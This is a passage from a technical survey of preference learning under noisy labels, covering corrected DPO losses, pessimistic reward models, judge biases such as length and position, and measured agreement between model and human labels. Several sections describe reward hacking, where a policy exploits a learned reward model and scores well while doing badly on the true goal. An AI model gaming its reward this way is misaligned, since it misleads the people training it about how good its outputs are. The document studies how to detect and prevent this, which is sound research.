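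With nine labels from this judge, A still wins the majority about 22 percent of the time, by luck. With 99 labels, that happens less than 1 percent of the time. The optimal policy also shifts. At $\beta = 0.5$, every extra 100 words multiplies an answer's odds by 2.7 without improving its quality, and more labels only make the estimate of that factor more precise.

The judge's noise rate can make its bias toward longer answers look harmless. If differences in quality (in points) and length (in hundreds of words) are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the judge's and people's scores order only 15 percent of pairs differently. In all of those pairs, the judge prefers the longer, worse answer. Random flips at the same rate would only double the number of labels needed.

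Even a small bias in the labels can noticeably change the policy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers raters whose shared working conditions bias them in the same direction on some kinds of prompt. In one example, the probability of preferring a response rises from 0.50 to 0.53. This adds 0.12 to the score difference, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it makes the optimal policy's odds of giving that response over the alternative 3.3 times as high. Detecting such a bias requires information from outside the labels, such as the small human sample that *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) combines with model labels.

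### Correcting for a known flip rate

Developers who know the rate of random flips can undo the shrinkage. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose a corrected loss called rDPO. Let $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ be the DPO loss on a pair as recorded, and $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ the loss with the winner and loser exchanged. The corrected loss is

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_\varepsilon = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

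To see why it works, write $\mathcal{L}_+$ for the loss on the true label and $\mathcal{L}_-$ for the loss on the reversed one. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the recorded label is correct, and the numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal{L}_+ - \varepsilon\mathcal{L}_-$. With probability $\varepsilon$ it is reversed, and the numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal{L}_- - \varepsilon\mathcal{L}_+$. When we average the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, the $\mathcal{L}_-$ terms cancel and the coefficient of $\mathcal{L}_+$ is $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$. Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ gives the loss on the true label.

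For example, if a policy scores the true winner 0.8 above the loser, the ordinary loss is 0.37. At a flip rate of 30 percent, the corrected loss is −0.23 when the label is right and 1.77 when it is wrong, and the weighted average is again 0.37. However, the correction makes the loss vary more with label errors, with a standard deviation of 0.92 at this flip rate and about 2 at 40 percent.

For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in $d$ known features, up to a normalising term, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the shortfall in reward is at most of the order of

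$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels. Squaring the first factor gives the same extra need for data as the simple calculation above. The proof also requires the initial model's responses to vary in every feature direction. When the researchers flipped 40 percent of the labels in a film-review task, rDPO reached a mean sentiment score of 0.99, against 0.88 for ordinary DPO.

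An earlier method, conservative DPO, adds the exchanged loss instead of subtracting it, which in effect applies the flips a second time. In the example with $p = 0.9$, its target probability is 0.56, lower than DPO's 0.66. This may reduce overfitting, but it does not recover the true preference.

### When the assumed rate is wrong

In practice nobody knows the flip rate, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation. If the loss assumes a rate $a$, its target probability for a pair is $(\tilde p - a)/(1-2a)$. For the pair that people prefer 90 percent of the time, with a true flip rate of 0.3, the targets are:

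| Assumed flip rate | Target probability | Target score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 (correct) | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.4 | above 1 | no finite value |

If the assumed rate of wrong labels is too low, the correction removes only part of the shrinkage. If it is too high, the target can exceed 1. No probability can reach such a target, so the loss keeps falling as the policy becomes more certain. This happens first for the pairs with the clearest preferences.

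Correcting for a flip rate that is right only on average can also fail. Suppose half the pairs have no flipped labels and the other half have 60 percent flipped, for an average of 30 percent, and people again prefer the better item 90 percent of the time. In the second half, the better item wins only 42 percent of the recorded comparisons. Correcting for a 30 percent flip rate lowers the target from 0.42 to 0.30, which strengthens the reversed preference. In the first half, the correction raises the target to 1.5, which no probability can reach, so the policy's confidence grows without limit.

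The corrected loss is also unbiased only on average over possible flips, but most pairs in a language dataset have a single label. On such a pair, the loss falls without limit as the policy's preference for the recorded winner grows, whether or not the label is right. The theorem avoids this by bounding the policy's parameters, but a large network trained for long enough could memorise the flipped labels.

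### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip probability depend on the pair. Their method, FA-DPO, minimises

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p_\theta + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p_\theta)\big]$$

where $p_\theta$ is the policy's probability for the recorded winner and $\varepsilon_x$ is the estimated probability that this particular label is wrong. A small logistic model computes $\varepsilon_x$ from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable the policy finds them, and the rewards implied by the policy. After a warm-up phase, training alternates between this model and the policy.

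The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the policy towards the recorded winner at a flip rate of 0.3. The losses have different overall scales, so the columns are most useful for comparing how a single loss treats different pairs.

| Loss | $p_\theta = 0.1$ | $p_\theta = 0.5$ | $p_\theta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| rDPO | 1.65 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
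| FA-DPO | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Unlike DPO and rDPO, FA-DPO makes only a small update when the policy disagrees with the label, because a flipped label is a likely explanation. It ignores the pair if the estimated flip rate is 0.5, and above 0.5 it trains the policy towards the response labelled as worse.

Xu and colleagues prove that the loss has the same minimiser as the ordinary loss on clean labels if the flip probabilities are correct. They also prove that gradient descent finds the parameters of the flip model quickly if the policy's preferences are correct. Each proof assumes what the other is meant to establish. This is a problem because replacing $p_\theta$ with $1-p_\theta$ and $\varepsilon_x$ with $1-\varepsilon_x$ leaves the loss unchanged. For example, if A wins 66 percent of recorded comparisons, a true preference of 0.9 with 30 percent flips fits the data as well as a preference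 of 0.1 with 70 percent flips. Which one training finds depends on the starting point and on how tightly the form of the flip model restricts the flip probabilities.

FA-DPO also cannot fully correct the judge that favours length. Its features include the size of the length difference but not which response is longer, so the flip model can learn that labels are unreliable when the lengths are very different, but not that the errors favour the longer response. Flips can also only weaken or reverse a preference, while this judge can strengthen one. If the better answer is 300 words longer, people would choose it 73 percent of the time and the judge chooses it 92 percent of the time, an increase that no flip probability can produce.

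In a test on the UltraFeedback dataset with 40 percent content-dependent label flips, a small model trained with FA-DPO ordered 71 percent of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 52 percent for DPO and 48 percent for rDPO. The test favours FA-DPO because it used a logistic model of the same general kind as FA-DPO's to select which labels to flip.

In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive a loss that equals FA-DPO's, up to a constant, when every pair has the same flip rate. They call it unbiased because its minimiser is correct. At other policies, the expected loss still differs from the clean loss, which is why Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had chosen rDPO over the same formula.

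Wang and colleagues also prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm if the true preference in every pair is certain ($p = 1$). The ideal score difference is then infinite, so the policy cannot overshoot it. Under this assumption, developers could handle flip rates that vary by pair by choosing a value above the highest one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, people often disagree. With an assumed rate of 0.4, the loss pushes the policy towards certainty on every pair with a recorded share above 60 percent, including those on which people really are split 65 to 35. The order remains correct, but the policy may move much too far from the reference model.

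Another option is to weight each label. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) estimate a reliability between 0 and 1 for every comparison while training the policy, and add a penalty for distrusting too many. They prove that, in a linear model, the method identifies flipped labels on pairs with a large enough margin if the initial fit already points in the right direction. It does not detect flips on near ties, but these do the least damage to the policy's ranking.

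### Order after a limited amount of training

A policy can order responses correctly without reaching the right score difference. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies how often a policy orders responses correctly after a limited number of training steps. It analyzes DPO and several related losses without any correction for noise.

In their model, every prompt has the same two possible answers, each a single token. Prompts for which the first answer is right cluster around one direction in the network's feature space, and the other prompts cluster around a second direction. The number of features is $d$, the number of labels is $N$, and $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. If the two directions are far enough apart, the flips are independent and

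$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

then with high probability the policy orders at most this share of new pairs wrongly:

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

The flip rate does not appear in the second formula. When the flip rate is below the threshold, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by enough for the first training steps to separate the clusters. When it is close to one half, the error rises roughly linearly towards 50 percent. More labels move the threshold closer to one half, and the number of labels needed again grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, apart from logarithmic factors.

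The guarantee depends heavily on tight clusters. With 512 features, the exponential is about $10^{-15}$ at $\gamma = 1$ but 0.47 at $\gamma = 1/8$, where it guarantees almost nothing. When Im and Li fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on flipped labels, accuracy also held up at higher flip rates for a behaviour whose two clusters were further apart.

Choosing between two fixed answers is a much simpler task than ranking free-form text. Im and Li also expect the theorem to hold when flip rates vary by pair, with the average in place of $\varepsilon$, but this requires the variation to be unrelated to content. Suppose the two clusters are equally large and at right angles, with 60 percent of the labels flipped in the first and none in the second. The average is 30 percent, yet the first training steps push the policy towards the wrong answer for the first cluster.

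### Overrated and underrated outputs

Errors where comparisons are sparse do disproportionate damage, because training steers the policy towards outputs with high estimated scores. Suppose one good output has a true score of 1 and appears in many comparisons, so its estimate has a standard error of only 0.1. A hundred poor outputs have true scores of 0 and appear in few comparisons, so their estimates have standard errors of 1. The highest estimate among the poor outputs averages 2.5. A policy trained to pick the output with the highest estimate will almost always choose a poor one, even though the estimates are correct on average.

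In reward hacking, a policy does well on a learned reward and badly on the true one. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) shows that a single comparison can cause it. In the paper's example, there are three possible responses, true rewards are between 0 and 1, and the data cover the good responses well. DPO still has at least a 10 percent chance of losing more than 0.15 in average reward, however large the dataset is.

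If a poor response C appears in one comparison on average, it appears in exactly one about 37 percent of the time. If its reward is one point below that of its rival A, people choose C 27 percent of the time. There is therefore about a 10 percent chance that C appears exactly once and is preferred to A. When this happens, DPO raises C above A as far as it can, because no other comparison contradicts the label.

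Keeping the policy close to the initial model does not prevent this. The penalty in DPO depends on how likely the initial model is to produce a response, not on how often people have compared it. If the initial model gives each of the three responses a probability of one third, the penalty for moving towards C is small. The result is consistent with more favourable theorems that assume the initial model generated the compared responses, which is not true of reused datasets.

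DPO can also underrate a good response. In a second case, the initial model is already the best available policy and usually gives a good response that the data barely cover. One unlucky comparison goes against that response, and DPO makes it much less likely. The policy loses more than 0.1 in average reward, again with a probability of at least 10 percent. This error is harder to notice in use because the underrated response stops appearing in the policy's output, whereas a person might see an overrated response and object to it.

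Model labels can make either error worse. If a reward model learns from the one stray comparison that C is better than A, it will repeat the mistake whenever it labels a pair containing C. A random error in the human data then becomes a systematic error in a much larger set of model labels.

### Pessimism and its cost

The usual remedy is pessimism, which Zhu and colleagues applied to reward models with linear features. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the version for control, in which the algorithm reduces the estimated value of each action in each state by a penalty that grows with the estimate's uncertainty. Because this favours behaviour that is well represented in the data, a policy trained on wrong rewards can still succeed in some simulated control tasks.

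In the example with one good output and a hundred poor ones, subtracting three standard errors from each estimate gives the good output a score of about 0.7. A poor output needs an estimate above 3.7 to beat that, and the chance that any of the hundred does is about 1 percent. But the rule would also reject most of the excellent outputs that people have rarely compared. One with a true score of 2 would beat the good output only about 5 percent of the time.

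A short argument shows what pessimism achieves. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy and $J^-(\pi)$ a lower limit that holds for every policy. If $\hat\pi$ has the highest lower limit, then

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J^-(\hat\pi) \ge J^-(\pi^*)$$

so its shortfall is at most $J(\pi^*) - J^-(\pi^*)$, the amount by which the lower limit underestimates the best policy. Uncertainty about poor policies drops out. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) therefore concludes that pessimism needs data covering one good policy, whereas choosing the highest estimate needs data covering all policies.

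*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives a bound of $2\gamma_N\sqrt{C^*-1}$ for choosing responses to prompts, where $\gamma_N$ reflects the error in the learned scores and $C^*$ is the average inverse of the reference model's probability for the best response. If that probability is always 1 in 5, the bound is $4\gamma_N$, and if it is always 1 in 1,001, the bound is about $63\gamma_N$. The algorithm needs $\gamma_N$ and the coverage of every candidate policy as inputs, which are hard to obtain for a language model.

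Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, put the pessimism into the reward model itself. Their method, PET, starts from a reward model trained on comparisons in the usual way and solves

$$\min_r \max_\pi\ \big[V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_D(r)$$

$V_r(\pi)$ is the average score that reward model $r$ gives to policy $\pi$, and $\mathcal{L}_D(r)$ is the model's loss on the comparisons. In each round, a base model generates 64 responses to a prompt, and training lowers the score of the highest-scoring one relative to a reference response. The loss term $\mathcal{L}_D(r)$ keeps the reward model consistent with the comparisons. As a result, high scores that the data don't support fall, while well-supported ones mostly stay high. If the true reward is among the functions the model can learn, the resulting policy does nearly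 as well as any comparable policy that the data cover.

In a summarisation task, the researchers trained policies by reinforcement learning on both kinds of reward model, with and without a penalty for moving away from the reference model. An LLM judge compared the results with summaries written by people. The policies won the following shares of comparisons:

| Reward model | With penalty | Without penalty |
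|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, the policy exploited the ordinary reward model and nearly always lost. The pessimistic reward model prevented this, but its best result was only 0.6 points higher than the ordinary model's with the penalty. Combining the pessimistic model with the penalty lowered the win rate, a sign of too much caution.

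Pessimism does not help with underrated outputs. Rashidinejad and Tian propose a pessimistic method called POWER, which trains the policy against the least favourable reward function that still fits the comparisons well. Given a suitable setting, it finds the best policy in their first three-response case, but it loses more than 0.2 in the second. They add dynamic labels, which change during training so that corrections fade quickly on rarely compared pairs. The policy keeps the initial model's preferences on those pairs and approaches the recorded shares on frequently compared ones. Where the data are thin, this preserves the initial model's bad preferences as well as its good ones.

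Pessimism also does not protect against a judge that favours length. If thousands of its labels involve long answers, the estimated value of length is precise, so the penalty for uncertainty is small and the policy still learns to write too much.

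## Measured agreement between model labels and human labels

On open-ended chat, the preference models with the best published scores agree with an individual's choice about 70 percent of the time. People often disagree with one another about the same pair of responses, so the other 30 percent of the models' labels are not necessarily wrong.

### The ceiling on agreement

Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.69. A perfect preference model predicts A, so it matches the label of a randomly chosen person 69 percent of the time, which is the most any model can achieve on such pairs. Two randomly chosen people both pick A with probability 0.476 and both pick B with probability 0.096, so they match each other about 57 percent of the time. The model does better because it always gives the majority's answer, while a person sometimes holds the minority view.

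The ceiling on agreement is higher when the reference label is a majority vote. If each person picks A with probability 0.69, the majority of three people picks A 77 percent of the time, and the majority of five picks it 82 percent. Scores against majority votes are therefore not comparable with scores against single votes.

Human agreement gives a rough idea of where the ceiling lies. Let $p \ge \tfrac12$ be the probability of the more popular choice on a pair, and let $g = 2p - 1$ be its lead. Two people agree on that pair with probability $(1+g^2)/2$, and a perfect model matches one person with probability $(1+g)/2$. If $a$ is the average agreement between two people over a whole dataset and $c$ is the ceiling, then

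$$a \;\le\; c \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) cite an agreement of about 63 percent between annotators of Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of chat comparisons, in *Diffusion Reward Models*. The ceiling on a model's agreement with the human labels in that dataset would then be between 63 and 75 percent. It is 75 percent if annotators split in the same proportion on every pair, and 63 percent if they are unanimous on about a quarter of the pairs and evenly split on the rest.

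A fair test of a model judge compares it with a person in the same position. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) makes this comparison on three software-engineering benchmarks, covering code summaries, commit messages and code readability. It leaves one person out of the human panel and measures how well that person and the judge each agree with the rest, separately for items with high and low human agreement. The best judges from the original studies scored below the left-out person overall. On code summaries with low human agreement, GPT-4-turbo had appeared to have an advantage at judging content, but a control that used only human ratings showed the same advantage.

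Ties also greatly affect measured agreement. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared the same 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. The researchers excluded one person who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves. In 63 percent of the disagreements among the other five, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

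Many benchmarks discard ties, which raises the maximum agreement a model can reach. A preference model that labels training data usually has to pick a winner on tied pairs, so its agreement with human labels on a benchmark without ties is likely to overstate its agreement on the training data.

### Noise rates up to 2024

In 2024, Gao and colleagues compiled noise rates from earlier papers. The rates were about 21 to 37 percent for reward models, 15 to 41 percent for feedback from language models and 19 to 37 percent for crowd workers. They differed more between datasets than between types of labeller. On summaries of Reddit posts, reward models had noise rates of 21 to 27 percent and language models 22 percent. On Meta's comparisons of helpfulness and safety, the rates were about 36 and 41 percent.

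These figures count every disagreement with a reference label as noise, so they include disagreement among people. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models, language models disagreed with the reference labels slightly less often (15 to 34 percent) than crowd workers did (19 to 37 percent). This can happen even if the language models are not better judges of quality, because a labeller that reliably gives the popular answer will match other people more often than a typical person does.

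### Chat and other text

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the largest current test of agreement with human votes. The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The researchers drew 50,000 votes so that 20 strong models appeared equally often, removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, and sampled 16,038 pairs from the rest. These pairs have one vote each, from a total of 6,120 people. The accuracy score leaves out ties.

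In 2024, a panel of LLM judges was the most accurate, at 68.6 percent, and the best reward model reached 66.6 percent. A simple rule that nearly always picked the longer answer scored 59.8 percent. In the comparison that Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored highest, at 70.6 percent. The comparison leaves out the strongest language models of 2026, which may do better.

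One human vote per pair is not enough to determine the highest score a model could reach, so a score of 70.6 percent is compatible with very different noise rates in the model's labels. If all voters would agree on every pair, about 29 percent of the model's labels are wrong. If voters would split 75 to 25 on every pair, a model that picked the less popular answer on only 9 percent of pairs would also score about 70.5 percent.

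Accuracy varies with the subject as well. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on arena prompts for which a person had picked a clear winner:

| Subject | Pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| General | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |

The samples are small, with standard errors of 2 to 4 points, but the proprietary model's agreement with human labels is higher in mathematics than in its other subjects by too much to be chance. People may agree with each other more about mathematical answers, which would raise the ceiling on a model's agreement with them in that subject. The gap between the two models has a different cause, since both labeled the same pairs and therefore had the same ceiling.

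*RewardBench 2* sets most of its reference labels without asking people which answer they prefer. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, started from about 3,000 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users, and kept 1,865 after filtering. A model normally has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25 percent. The source of the labels differs by domain:

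- For factual accuracy, two language models judged each answer separately, and the researchers kept only answers on which both agreed.
- For precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u", a program checked each answer.
- For mathematics, a majority vote proposed the correct answers and people then checked every example.
- For safety, GPT-4o applied written rubrics and people checked the results.
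- For focus, a language model altered the prompt slightly to produce answers that missed the original question.
- For ties, the researchers wrote questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checked them by hand.

The best of the more than 100 models tested averaged 84.1 percent. It scored 98.4 percent on focus and 96.7 percent on safety, but only 66.3 percent on precise instructions. That last figure is lower than it would be on pairs because the model had to choose among four answers. If the three comparisons with bad answers were independent, 66.3 percent would correspond to about 87 percent on single pairs.

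One reward model can score higher than another on human votes but lower on constructed labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares reward models trained on different public datasets. The model trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes scored 69.4 percent on PPE's human votes but 52.2 percent on the constructed labels of *RewardBench 2*. A model trained on a mixture of preference data from the OLMo 2 project scored 63.1 percent on PPE's human votes and 66.7 percent on *RewardBench 2*.

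### Personal preferences

A model can agree with the average voter and still be wrong about particular people. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built 2,830 pairs from questions that came with a list of what the individual user wanted from an answer. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that followed the list and another that deliberately avoided it. The response that followed the list counts as the winner, so the label comes from how the pair was built and not from the user's own choice.

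Five people rated every response from 1 to 5, and the researchers regenerated the unsatisfactory ones. The winning responses averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for meeting the user's wishes, and the losing ones averaged about 1.5. The gap was smaller on general qualities, where the winning responses scored 4.9 to 5.0 and the losing ones 4.3 to 4.7.

The best model, again Gemini-3-Flash, picked the winner 72 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the subject. The models in this test did not see the user's history, so many of their errors reflect missing information. The history was left out because Ma and colleagues found that adding it to the input of standard reward models made them less accurate. The models could also use small differences in general quality to pick the winner, so the test may overstate how well they can predict an individual's taste.

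Overall agreement is a poor guide to a model's accuracy when users have different preferences. If 80 percent of users prefer concise answers and 20 percent prefer detailed ones, a model that always favours the concise answer matches 80 percent of human labels on such pairs but is wrong every time for the users who prefer detail.

Human judges often disagree with each other. In MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judge each pair of responses, Wang and colleagues found votes for both responses on 46 percent of the pairs. The judges agreed much more often about harmlessness and were unanimous on 87 percent of the examples.

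### Images and robots

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* reports that the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL matched human labels on about 83 percent of image pairs from Pick-a-Pic and 93 percent of those from HPDv2, both public datasets. The older model CLIP matched only 50 percent on Pick-a-Pic, no better than guessing.

Both of the higher figures come from filtered data. The researchers ranked the pairs in each dataset with PickScore, a reward model trained on human choices between images, and kept the top 5,000. This removed many ambiguous or poor pairs, so agreement on unfiltered pairs would probably be lower. In the remaining errors, Qwen2.5-VL tended to favour a coherent scene and a consistent style, while people cared more about photographic realism.

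Reward models for robots agree with people much less often on tasks that require care. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three of them on videos from RoboArena, a project in which people score robots' attempts at tasks from 0 to 100. The researchers compared attempts at the same task under similar starting conditions and dropped pairs with equal scores. The three reward models ordered 72 to 77 percent of pairs as people did when the robot only had to pick up and place an object. Accuracy fell to roughly 60 to 65 percent for turning objects and pouring, and to 52 to 62 percent for using tools.

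The models typically erred by rewarding visible progress despite a failure that a person would penalise. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept giving high rewards. In another, two of the models raised their rewards while nuts spilled beside the plate. Tian and colleagues attribute these mistakes to training data that contained mostly successful attempts. One model uses GPT-5 to assign rewards, and adding videos of real failures to its prompt brought it closer to people's rankings.

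Near ties may contribute to the decline, along with difficulty. A one-point difference on a 100-point scale counts as a strict preference, just like the difference between complete success and complete failure. If most attempts at tool use fail in similar ways, more pairs of attempts are near ties, and the person's scores for them are also less reliable.

### Repeated votes and panels of judges

An LLM judge may answer the same question differently each time, so developers sometimes ask it several times and take the majority answer. This makes the label more consistent, but brings it closer to people's preferences only if the judge's usual answer is right.

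Suppose a random person prefers A 69 percent of the time, but the judge picks B in 80 percent of its runs because B is longer. A single vote from the judge matches a random person's choice 39 percent of the time. Taking the majority of nine votes gives B in 98 percent of cases, which lowers the match rate to 32 percent but raises the chance that two repetitions of the procedure agree from 68 to 96 percent. A developer who measured only consistency would see a large improvement.

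*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a case in which two small judges gave highly repeatable ratings that correlated only weakly with a human panel's. It also cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families followed human ratings more closely than one large judge did. A majority vote of three judges would be right 84 percent of the time if each judge were right 75 percent of the time and their mistakes were independent.

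Judges built from different models can still make the same mistakes. *LLMAdBench* (2026) concerns advertising in chat answers, and its human labelers could choose the first answer, the second or a tie. Eight LLM judges agreed with each other on 69 to 73 percent of items, depending on the test condition, but their majority vote matched the human label on only 48 to 50 percent. A small model trained on human preferences did better than the panel of judges.

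In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts judged each of 100 comparisons between research plans. GPT-5-Thinking matched the experts' majority 75.3 percent of the time, Gemini-2.5-Pro 73.9 percent, and the majority vote of a panel of three language models 69.2 percent. The panel's figure is uncertain by about 9 points, which is too much to conclude that the panel did worse than either single model, but there is no sign that using a panel improved agreement.

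The two individual judges also differ more in kappa than in raw agreement, with a kappa of 0.44 for GPT-5-Thinking and 0.27 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Each comparison paired a plan from a specially trained model with one from the original model. If the experts and a judge both usually favour the trained model's plan, they will often agree even if the judge cannot tell when the experts would prefer the other plan. The reported values imply a chance agreement of 56 percent for GPT-5-Thinking and 64 percent for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

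### Near ties and unfamiliar material

Preference models fail most often where people disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns. An LLM judge matched their unanimous rating on 93 percent of those turns with a two-point scale and 63 percent with a finer scale. Its agreement with the most common human rating fell as the panel became more divided. These ratings are of single responses, not pairs, but the pattern matches the theory's prediction for pairs with small margins.

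A model's uncertainty can help find such cases. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model that produces a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. On the helpfulness pairs of RMB, another benchmark for reward models, it was right 80.8 percent of the time. When they dropped the 30 percent of pairs on which the two ranges were hardest to tell apart, accuracy on the rest rose to 88.1 percent, which implies about 64 percent on the dropped pairs. Accuracy rose partly because this removed some of the model's mistakes and partly because it removed pairs whose reference label is itself doubtful.

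Frick and colleagues scored a subset of PPE in which the two responses resembled each other, and the best panel of judges agreed with voters on 68.2 percent of pairs, against 68.6 percent overall. Similar wording does not make a pair a near tie, because two nearly identical answers can differ in one decisive detail. Very different answers can also be equally good.

The robot results and the profile of the Arena-trained reward model suggest that agreement also tends to fall on material unlike the training data. There is less evidence about answers from newer policies. The voters in PPE compared answers from models released by the middle of 2024, so even a PPE score from September 2026 measures agreement about old outputs. A preference model that labels answers from a current policy may agree with humans more or less often than the published scores indicate.

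### Length, position and authorship

Answer length strongly influences both human and model labels. The next table compares accuracy on all PPE pairs with accuracy on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer.

| Labeller | All pairs | Shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of LLM judges | 68.6% | 55.3% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 55.8% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9% | 39.2% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 62.7% |
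| Rule favouring the longer answer | 59.8% | 6.1% |

The length rule fails on about 40 percent of all pairs. The panel of judges agreed with voters on 55 percent of the pairs where the shorter answer won. If those pairs make up most of the length rule's failures, the panel agreed with voters on roughly 77 percent of the remaining pairs.

Bias explains at most part of this gap. The subset selects votes that go against a general tendency, so even an excellent model should do worse on it. If people choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60 percent of the time, a perfect model would always predict the longer one and would score zero on the pairs where the shorter one won. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward had the highest accuracy on this subset and one of the lowest overall, which suggests that it gives length less weight than voters do. Starling-RM-34B probably gives length too much weight.

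Position bias affects judges that see both answers in one prompt. A judge may, for example, favour the first answer regardless of content. Ma and colleagues therefore randomised the order, which keeps the errors from consistently favouring one kind of answer but does not remove them. If a pipeline always puts the newer model's answer first, a bias towards the first answer becomes a systematic preference for that model. A reward model that scores each answer separately has no position bias.

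LLM judges also tend to prefer their own text. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* notes that later research links this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, so it can extend to text from other models. Shuffling the order in which the judge sees the texts does not affect this preference.

*CHARM* (2025) compares the average scores that five reward models gave to various language models with those language models' ratings on Chatbot Arena. Scores generally rose with ratings, but the reward models gave some language models much higher scores than their ratings justified. If such a reward model labels pairs from several sources, its errors will consistently favour the same sources. Because the comparison uses averages, it can reveal a favoured source but not which individual labels are wrong.

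### Distance from the training data

Even if a reward model makes more errors on unfamiliar material, a simple measure of each output's distance from the model's training data may not be enough to identify which scores to distrust. An experiment in *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for this doubt.

The researchers trained a language model with DPO at three values of $\beta$, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. They then continued training each version online with rewards from three small reward models, and used school mathematics problems as the test. They measured distance by comparing the direction of the reward model's internal representation of each response with the average direction of the training examples, and uncertainty by how much the three reward models' scores differed.

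| $\beta$ | Distance from training data | Disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | about 0.175 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | between the other two | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | about 0.163 | 2.09 |

As $\beta$ rose, the responses moved closer to the centre of the training data, but the reward models disagreed more about them. Coverage theory may explain why. If the training pairs never varied in length, for example, three reward models can give length different weights and so disagree about two new answers that are both near the training average. Distance from that average does not measure whether the training pairs varied in length.

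The experiment is weak evidence for any general rule. It has only three settings, and three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues measured distance before the online training and disagreement during it, so the two columns may describe different responses. They also write in the paper's introduction and conclusion that a high $\beta$ pushes responses away from the reward model's training data, which contradicts the measured distances.

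Disagreement between reward models also differs from error. Three models trained on similar data can share a mistake, and they can all order a pair correctly while disagreeing about the size of the score difference. Sahoo and colleagues compared the learned reward with the share of correct answers, and they report that reward hacking grew with $\beta$. But their measure divides each reward by its starting value, and it reached minus three million at the lowest $\beta$, so it is a poor basis for comparing the three settings.

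## Simulated control tasks with a known reward

In a simulated control task, the simulator computes a true reward for every step. Researchers can check each of the preference model's labels against that reward, then run the finished policy and measure its return. They can also train a second policy on correct labels for the same pairs. Apart from chance, any difference in return between the two policies comes from the label errors.

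A scripted oracle produces the correct labels by adding up the reward over each segment and picking the segment with the higher total. It gives the same answer every time, even when the two totals are almost equal. Its labels don't reflect anything in a clip that matters to people but is missing from the reward formula. They are also not always the most useful labels. On one set of recordings of a one-legged hopping robot, Luu and colleagues found that scripted labels, even in large numbers, did not help any of the methods they compared, so they used human labels instead.

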